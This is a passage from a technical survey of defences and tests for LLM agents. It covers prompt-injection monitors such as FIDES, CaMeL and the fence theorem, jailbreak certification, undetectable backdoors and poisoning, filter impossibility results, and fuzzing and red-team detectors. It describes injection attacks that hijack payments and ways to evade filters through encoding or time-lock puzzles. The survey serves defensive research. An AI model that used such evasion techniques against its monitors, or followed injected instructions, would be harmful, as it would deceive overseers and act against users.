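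FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call. The first requires an action with consequences to be based on trusted data, and the second requires everyone who will receive a message to have permission to read its contents. The second check alone would not stop an injected instruction from triggering a message, but it would limit what the message could disclose.

Used on their own, these labels would act much like a fence, because once the model had read one untrusted email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the main model. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

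1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The main model sees the answer. Its label records that it is untrusted but carries only one bit, so the policy can make an exception for it.
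4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model puts the meeting details into a second variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable. FIDES checks the labels, and the tool receives the details.

A malicious email could still lead to a false meeting in the calendar, but so could an ordinary email containing a false request. The attacker cannot instruct the main model to do anything else, because the model never reads the attacker's text.

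FIDES deliberately guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers direct flows of private data into outgoing messages, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning outgoing calls once the agent has read anything private. Dongol demonstrates the gap with an agent that sends one of two harmless fixed messages. Both pass a check on data labels, but an injected instruction can make the choice between them depend on the user's private notes.

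### What the AgentDojo results measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a payment, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals that an attacker tries to achieve through text the agent reads. The testers pair each user task with the injection tasks for the same environment, and ordinary code checks whether the user's task or the attacker's was completed.

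With GPT-4o, a basic agent without label checks let 152 attacks succeed. FIDES let 21 succeed with its checks off and none with them on. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. The test therefore shows only that the checks work when the labels are right, and a developer with a new product has no list of the fields that attackers will use. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the result is not evidence about that exception.

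Label checks reduced the number of tasks the agents could complete. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

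### LLMbda: proving noninterference for the software that calls the model

A proof can rule out errors like the gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model have labels. If a program branches on a secret, anything it produces inside that branch also counts as secret. The program can also copy or clear the conversation, so a developer can build a quarantined model within the language.

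Their main theorem is a probabilistic form of noninterference. It concerns an observer who can see only some labels, and two starting situations that look identical to that observer, such as the same request with different private files. Each situation produces a probability distribution over the results the observer can see. Strict noninterference would require the two distributions to be equal.

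The theorem is slightly weaker, because secrets may still affect whether the program finishes. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of the observable result q in the two situations. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes or that a label check stops it. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every q:

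μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1. Neither can then be smaller than ω anywhere, so the two distributions are equal and the observer learns nothing. In general, if the program fails to finish with probability d₁ in one situation and d₂ in the other, the difference between the distributions has a limit:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

For example, if the failure probabilities are 2% and 4%, the left-hand side is at most 3%, and the probability of any one observable result differs by at most 4 percentage points.

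Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by defining a modified way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see. The modified run gives the same distribution in both situations because it never uses the data that differs between them. It also produces each observable result at least as often as the original run, so its distribution can serve as ω.

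The theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running. It also covers the actual software, because Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and the proofs describe the same interpreter that calls the model. They had to assume that the model's responses follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. They also treated all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real mail server would be outside it, and the guarantee would depend on labelling its data correctly.

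Strict labels would prevent some legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file. LLMbda therefore lets a program "endorse" data, which means relabelling it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, whatever the attacker writes. But endorsement can let the attacker's data influence actions such as payments.

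### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent first rewrites its program on artificial data until it works, so that errors caused by real data cannot influence the rewriting. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, which covered sixteen tasks, nine attacks and three models, with each combination run three times.

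Both successes came from the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instructions and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also cannot complete the legitimate task.

The overall success rate of 0.15% makes the test look stronger than it was. In 97 of the 144 task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the agent's program, so it would generally have failed even without label checks. The other 47 combinations had 423 runs, but repetitions of the same combination are not independent trials. Even for a model that resisted every attack in this group, Garby and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval for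 the resistance rate has a lower limit of 92.4%. The theorem is much better evidence that secrets are safe than this experiment could be.

The experiment is more useful for measuring what security costs. Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the completion rates were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
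|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 30.0% |

With its checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only about half as many tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL more favourably, as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. The banking tasks may be unusually hard for CaMeL because several require acting on untrusted files.

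Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks on comes partly from enforcing only a subset of CaMeL's policies and from being able to endorse data, not just from better tracking. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, task completion without attacks fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. With only 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are at least about 20 percentage points, so the difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks could easily be chance.

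### Relative security and the fence theorem

Relative security, the alternative to noninterference mentioned earlier, allows disclosures that are part of the task. To prove it, Dongol's PlanTERS framework compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of a secret, the attacker could also have distinguished them using the reference agent, perhaps with a different email. This definition allows the agent to leak a calendar if an honest meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the same calendar, but it doesn't allow the agent to leak a password reset code if no email could make the reference agent reveal it.

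This definition can be too weak. If the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a secret whether the guess is right, then for any two possible secrets, some guess distinguishes them. The real agent could therefore send out the whole secret and still count as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which prevents this by not letting the choice of guess depend on the secret.

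The fence theorem proves that a fence provides relative security, including the stricter version, for every plan that meets its conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and no trusted input restores them.
- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
- The model may put any secret into that call, but when it follows injected instructions cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
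- The attacker sees the contents and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing or any refused requests.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the same next step of the plan, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model cannot keep following injected instructions for ever.

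The condition about the monitor's responses may be hard to meet in practice. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe explains each refusal so that the model can try another approach. The theorem does not cover a model that uses these explanations to choose when to follow an injected instruction.

Dongol applied the framework to 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six the verdict depends on what the attacker can see or how the model and its surroundings behave. Most of the ten secure verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all the results.

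Several of the verdicts concern common defences. Marking untrusted text and asking the model not to follow it is secure only if the model complies, which the proof cannot establish. Limiting an agent to one message per run fails if an injected call uses up the allowance first. One agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure, but only because its monitor also blocks the honest reply. Each negative result gives testers a ready-made test case, made up of an attacker's input, two secrets, and the observation that distinguishes them.

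A verdict may not hold after a developer changes the agent's tools. The agent that was safe with only inbox access or only web access leaked when it had both. Removing a tool can also turn a secure verdict into an insecure one, because the reference agent loses the tool too and may no longer make the disclosure that justified the real agent's disclosure.

PlanTERS covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, systems of several agents, or attacker-run tools whose answers can depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine. The developer of an email assistant that decides what to do after reading each message would have to redesign it before using the fence theorem.

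### Wrong policies and hijacking without a leak

A monitor can perfectly enforce a policy that is wrong. For example, if the policy lets all of the user's contacts receive private files, the monitor will not stop a leak to the wrong contact. Relative security also does not rule out excessive caution, since a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it.

Some policies also depend on judgements that ordinary code cannot make reliably, such as whether a message contains confidential business information. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier assigns two messages probabilities of 45% and 25% of being sensitive. A monitor that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately would allow the agent to send material based on both. But the probability that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

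The monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation without assuming independence, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. But the calculation assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier less accurate, which is doubtful when the text comes from a stranger's email. The bound is therefore better suited to accidental disclosures than to deliberate attacks.

An attacker may also want to change what the agent does without learning any secrets. Relative security does not rule out such hijacking. An assistant can satisfy it while sending out the user's calendar in response to an injected instruction, provided an honest meeting request would have had the same result. The payment attack on Randori succeeded without revealing private data. In FIDES, a malicious email can make the isolated model produce an empty summary without violating the basic policy. A stricter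 policy could require the summary to be trusted, but it would prevent the assistant from sending summaries of strangers' emails.

These methods help least with dosing advice. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check labels only before tool calls, so their system, FIDES, would not block a reply telling the user to double a dose. FIDES could check replies too, but its labels show where text came from and who may read it, not whether it contains medical advice.

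## What can be proved about the model itself

A proof that the assistant never gives dosing advice would have to cover the text the model itself writes. Researchers can prove some things about a model's output, input filter, training and internal calculations, but these results are usually much narrower than the claim the developer wants to make.

### Constrained decoding: guarantees about form

A language model writes one token at a time, and ordinary code can step in before each choice. In constrained decoding, the developer defines a set of permitted outputs, often with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the tokens allowed after a text x as:

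c(x) = {v : some continuation y makes xvy a permitted output}

The software sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, and the model generates its next token from these new probabilities. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) proves that every output this procedure completes obeys the grammar. The guarantee holds for any prompt, including a malicious one, because the model doesn't affect which tokens the software allows. A developer can ban a phrase in the same way, with a grammar that permits only texts without it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple program can search a text for a list of banned phrases in as many steps as the text has characters.

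However, the procedure may not finish. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that a model can keep choosing allowed tokens and still reach its length limit with an incomplete output, such as half a tool request. Their decoder estimates how far each option is from a valid ending and avoids those that would take too long.

Masking tokens also changes what the model writes. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), the mask depends on whether a valid continuation exists, but not on how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies with token A and 10% with token B, and that 1% of the replies starting with A are valid, while all of those starting with B are. If the software discarded invalid replies, only about 8% of the remaining ones would start with A. With masking, 90% still do, and the software forces them into endings the model would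 rarely have chosen. Tests of the unconstrained model may therefore poorly predict how the constrained one behaves.

A much bigger limitation, shared by any ban on a string, is that the model can still give the same dose in other words, another language or code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that an encoded text is as harmful as the original if the recipient can decode it. The developer could permit only a short list of approved replies, but the assistant could then no longer write ordinary emails. Using the list only for health questions would be more practical, but something would have to recognise those questions, and the guarantee would not cover any it missed.

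### Domain certification: bounding the probability of a text

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit how often a system can produce a given text. Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text from the intended domain:

1. L writes a candidate reply y to the prompt x.
2. The software compares L(y | x), the probability that L gave to this reply, with G(y), the probability of the same text under the guide. The guide never sees the prompt.
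3. If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), the software sends the reply. N is the number of tokens in the reply, and k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in total, after which the system declines to answer.

The software can accept y only if L's probability of writing it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so this is also the most that one attempt can contribute to the chance of sending y. Adding up the attempts gives a bound for the combined system M:

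M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise the bound by finding a cleverer one.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts from its intended domain, at least 95% of out-of-domain texts had a bound below 1 in 10 billion in all three tests. The medical system had to wrongly reject 15% of in-domain texts to bring the bound for every out-of-domain test text below 1 in 100,000. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that bound, and to 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

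Each of these bounds applies to a single text, but a forbidden reply can be worded in a vast number of ways. If a trillion replies each had a bound of 1 in 10 billion, the bounds would add up to 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the sum over all forbidden texts, so they certify the worst text in a finite sample instead.

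Dosing advice would be a difficult case because it can be very short. If k = 5, T = 1 and the guide gives each token an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the bound for a ten-token reply is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. For a three-token reply, it rises to 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. The guide's probabilities also don't depend on the question, so "Twice a day" gets the same probability whether the user asks how often to check an inbox, where the answer is harmless, or how often to take a pill, where it is not.

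*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the overall risk of unsafe output, which is closer to what the developer needs. But it defines the risk of a reply as one minus a guardrail model's safety score for that reply. If the guardrail gives high safety scores to some kinds of unsafe dosing advice, the certified risk will be too low.

### Erase-and-check: filters that withstand added text

Some attacks add tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check. It deletes different sets of tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than erase-and-check is set to delete, one of the shortened versions is the harmful request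 without the additions. The prompt is then certain to be rejected, provided that the filter flags that version.

The cost depends on where the added tokens could be. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 might be additions, the filter has to run:

- 21 times if the additions can only be at the end
- 1,811 times if they form one block anywhere in the prompt
- more than 10²⁰ times if they can be scattered throughout it

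Each run also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 runs would reject about 19% of harmless prompts. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy on safe prompts fell as the number of deletions grew.

Later defences use random sampling to avoid checking every combination. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies many random subsets of a prompt's tokens and certifies how many token edits the overall decision can withstand. If each subset keeps k of N tokens and the attacker has edited R of them, the probability that a subset avoids every edit is:

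C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 tokens and three edits, a random subset of 20 tokens has about a 51% chance of avoiding all the edits. Smaller subsets avoid the edits more often but give the classifier less text to judge. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and aims to preserve more of the model's helpfulness.

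All these guarantees hold only for attacks of an assumed form. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, points out that when an attack takes another form, the certificate does not apply and safety depends on the model alone. A request rewritten from scratch does not fit the assumption that the attacker adds a few tokens to a recognisable original. Prompt injection fits even less well, because the attacker writes the whole email.

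### Differential privacy: limiting what one training record can change

A model can also leak private data from its training. If the developer trained the assistant on customers' emails, it might repeat a passage from one customer's mail to another. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

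P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less including the record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Because the inequality holds for every set of possible results, it also covers anything people do with the model later, including attacks not yet invented.

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by calculating how each example would change them. The private version caps each example's contribution and adds random noise to the total, which hides the effect of any one example.

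Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would have a one in a million chance of producing a phone number when trained without a given record, adding that record can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. Training could use the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, which provides practically no protection because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. A customer's phone number might appear in hundreds of emails, which would raise ε even further.

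The noise also makes the model less capable. These are its scores on three benchmarks, in per cent, alongside two models trained without differential privacy:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

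VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it was less factual than Gemma 3, with an average accuracy of 39.5% on science topics compared with Gemma 3's 50.4%. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma uses the training data of the older Gemma 2.

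The developers also tested for memorised text by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the memorisation rate is about 3 in a million for passages sampled and prompted this way. Canary audits, which plant unique markers in the training data, are another way to check.

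Differential privacy in training protects only the training data, so it is relevant to only part of the claim that the assistant never sends private data to an outsider. It does not protect the emails the assistant reads while working, because they are part of its prompt.

### Neural-network verification: what verifiers could prove in 2026

A neural network is a fixed calculation, so it is possible in principle to prove what it will do for every input in a region, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph. The leading tools calculate upper and lower limits for the values in each layer. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again. They end with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

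Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed. Three of the benchmarks give an idea of what the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, could verify:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the classification | Proved in 18 of 18 cases |
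| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the classification | Proved in 123 of 200 cases |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same classification | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples |

The vision transformers are the more relevant image networks, because large language models are also transformers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This result needs some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, leaving few that would expose a tool that reported false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN had one result marked incorrect. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

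The sentence classifiers are closest to the email assistant's problem, since one of them concerns harmful medical advice from chatbots. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as a point. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing the resulting points, and the verifier checks every point in that box. The box contains infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase could fall outside it, and a counterexample might not correspond to any real sentence.

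*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies attention heads in an actual language model, GPT-2 small from 2019. An attention head is a component that determines how much information to take from each token in the text. Ataei calculated limits on how far a head's output can move when its inputs change, typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from earlier methods. If the token doing the attending can vary as well as the others, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, which means that no known method can solve every such problem efficiently. If that token is fixed, or if the only changes are substitutions from a list, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently.

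A limit proved for one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads does not determine what the model writes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, but reports that current tools work only on small networks. Verifying that the assistant never gives dosing advice would also require a mathematical definition of dosing advice, which nobody has.

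### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious company hired to train a model could add a backdoor that its customer could not find with any feasible amount of testing. The trigger depends on a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that signatures are secure and that the customer can only run the model and see its answers.

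The 2022 paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can inspect the trained model and all its training data. This result is more limited because it applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly generated features and requires the malicious trainer to control the random numbers. Both results concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and neither implies that a particular language model has a backdoor.

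A developer who cannot detect a backdoor can still use a permission check to limit the harm it does. If the threat is tampered data rather than a dishonest trainer, the developer may also be able to prove that a limited amount of tampering could not have caused a given output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among their outputs. Changing one record affects only one model, so it can reduce the winning output's lead by at most two votes. If that lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k records cannot alter the result. The 2026 method extends this to generated text and certifies that such changes could not have forced an output from a harmful set. The method requires training many models, and someone must define the harmful set in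 advance.

### Why no filter can judge every meaning

Glukhov and colleagues gave two arguments that filtering by meaning has limits. The first concerns programs that a model writes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, which real computers don't have.

Their other argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. If the recipient might know that code, the permitted text could be a forbidden message in disguise, so the filter would have to block it too. The only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply any such code on request, that the filter does not know which codes the recipient can read,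 and that an encoded message counts as equivalent to the original.

These assumptions describe a recipient who is trying to evade the filter. They don't apply to an assistant that gives unrequested dosing advice in plain English, which a filter may well catch. They are more realistic for stolen private data, because the attacker who receives the message can also choose the code.

Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter, which blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. This is because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

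The theorem does not rule out a perfect filter for any real model, because real models have a maximum output length. It also does not imply that errors are common, because the infinitely many texts that a filter misjudges could be ones that the model almost never writes. But an attacker can seek out those texts. If one task in 1,000 came from an attacker who got a forbidden output past the filter 10% of the time, there would be about 100 violations in a million tasks, however accurate the filter was on ordinary mail.

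Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and find the request, but the filter does not. They also prove that even filters that run longer than the model can miss some harmful outputs, but for this result they construct the definition of harm as well as the model.

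They admit that their models are contrived, so these theorems do not show that filters fail on the models people use. But the theorems do undermine any general promise that a small, fast filter can make an untrusted model safe. The theorem about prompts does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, and neither theorem rules out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

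None of these results weakens the permission check on tool calls. For rules that depend on meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. The developer's limit on dosing replies already takes this form.

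## Searching for violations with fuzzing and red teaming

If a developer cannot prove that a violation is impossible, the next best evidence is a thorough search that finds none. Fuzzing automatically tests a system with large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. In red teaming, people, often helped by software, attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

Fuzzing is very good at finding faults. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects. But a search that doesn't find a fault is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it.

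### A fuzzing loop for the email assistant

For the email assistant, the loop might work like this:

1. The developer collects seeds, which are starting inputs. Each consists of a user's request, an inbox and some files, taken from past logs with the private details replaced.
2. A program or another language model mutates a seed. It might reword the request, alter an email or document, or change a tool's reply, for example by replacing a list of contacts with an error message.
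3. The altered input runs in a test copy of the pipeline, which has fake accounts and a mail server that delivers nothing. Software resets the copy after every run.
4. A detector checks the outputs and logs for violations.
5. If the assistant did something new, such as calling its tools in a new order, the fuzzer keeps that input as a seed for further mutation.
6. If the detector found a violation, another program reduces the input to a small case that still causes it.

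*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this loop to a harmless kind of fault, in which an agent misuses correct information from its long-term memory. Its tool, U-Fuzz, starts from a saved memory and a question about it. U-Fuzz changes either the question or the memory, but not both, so testers know which change caused a difference. It also checks that each altered case is valid, for instance that a fact meant to be missing is actually missing. The original and altered cases run in separate copies, because an agent may write to its memory while answering and contaminate the next test.

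Zhang and colleagues measured how much the feedback in step 5 contributes. Their fuzzer, VeriGrey, searches for prompt injections in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES. It mutates a seed more often if the seed led the agent to call a new tool, a new pair of consecutive tools or a new sequence of tools. With GPT-4.1 and at most 100 runs per user task, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals. Without feedback, it achieved 59.6%, and its success rate on the hardest goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

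A simpler fuzzer, with no feedback and cruder mutations, achieved only 37.7% of the goals. A developer who relied on it would have seen no violations for many goals that a better search could reach with the same number of runs.

The reduction in step 6 can use delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing input and retests the remainder until removing any other part makes the failure disappear. *DDOR* (2026) applies this method to prompts that models refuse unnecessarily. In one example, it traced the refusal to the phrase "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". Reduction is slower with language models because each retest needs several runs. If an input causes a violation 30% of the time, ten runs will still produce no violation about 3% of the time.

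### Exact and judged detectors

The detector for forbidden tool calls compares the tool log with the permitted list, so it makes no errors of judgement, but it can miss a tool that acts without leaving a log entry. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) used this kind of detector, counting an attack as successful only if the model executed the forbidden call.

Dosing advice and paraphrased secrets need a judged detector, usually another model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight detectors from published red-teaming studies to the same 1,040 responses. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses as successful attacks. Four of the detectors made these errors:

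| Detector | Successful attacks missed, out of 48 | Other responses wrongly flagged, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

For one of the two models tested, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation and 5.0% according to a single annotator's labels. Some of these differences come from definitions. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another annotator might have counted the errors differently.

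*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against human labels for 600 attempted attacks. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, a search that produced exactly one violation would report a clean result almost a quarter of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges could also greatly exaggerate attackers' success. On 6,442 samples with human-verified labels, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False alarms are a particular problem if the detector's verdicts guide the search, because the fuzzer may concentrate on inputs that the detector wrongly flags. U-Fuzz avoids this by selecting seeds for new behaviour, without using the verdicts.

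### Metamorphic checks

A detector often has no correct answer to compare an output with, but it can use a metamorphic check, which compares the outputs for two related inputs. For example, an assistant's answer should keep the same meaning when a user rewords the question, and the assistant should give the new number when a contact's phone number changes. The paired test for leaks, which changes only the private data, is also a metamorphic check.

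U-Fuzz checks a separate expectation for each kind of memory change. After someone deletes a fact, the agent should stop using it. After an update, the test fails if the agent's memory search ranks the old value above the new one, even when the final answer is right.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study that collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on three older language models, including GPT-4. In about 560,000 tests, the failure rate averaged 18% and reached 80% for some relations. Many of these failures were false alarms, because a supposedly equivalent rewording can change the meaning, and software may fail to recognise that two differently worded answers are the same.

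*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Tests failed all ten runs for 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms, so persistent failure did not distinguish between them.

A metamorphic check can also miss a violation that occurs on both inputs. If the assistant recommends the same dose for two wordings of a question, the answers match and the test passes.

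### What coverage can mean

Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised. Testers of ordinary software often count branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works badly for agents because the important decisions happen inside the model, and the same surrounding code may run for very different actions. VeriGrey therefore counts sequences of tool calls.

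Data flows are another option. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for chains of tools in which one tool's output becomes the next one's input. For the email assistant, a path from the mailbox to a web request would deserve more tests than a path from the calendar to a reminder. Testers can also count the states an agent has reached, for example by tracking which memory entries it has retrieved. Meng and colleagues found that reaching many entries was not enough, because further failures appeared when the agent retrieved the same entries in new combinations or orders.

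U-Fuzz also measures mutation coverage, the share of its planned changes that it has run. Each planned change combines a seed, a type of mutation and a target, such as one memory entry. Complete coverage means that the fuzzer has run every planned change, but those changes cannot cover every way of phrasing a request.

Topic coverage depends on how closely the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. On one measure of word similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other but only 0.057 when compared with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore covered ordinary use poorly. They might still resemble real attacks, which the comparison did not include.

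Researchers have also tried counting neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. The simplest measure is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several more complex measures on older language models such as BERT and Llama 2.

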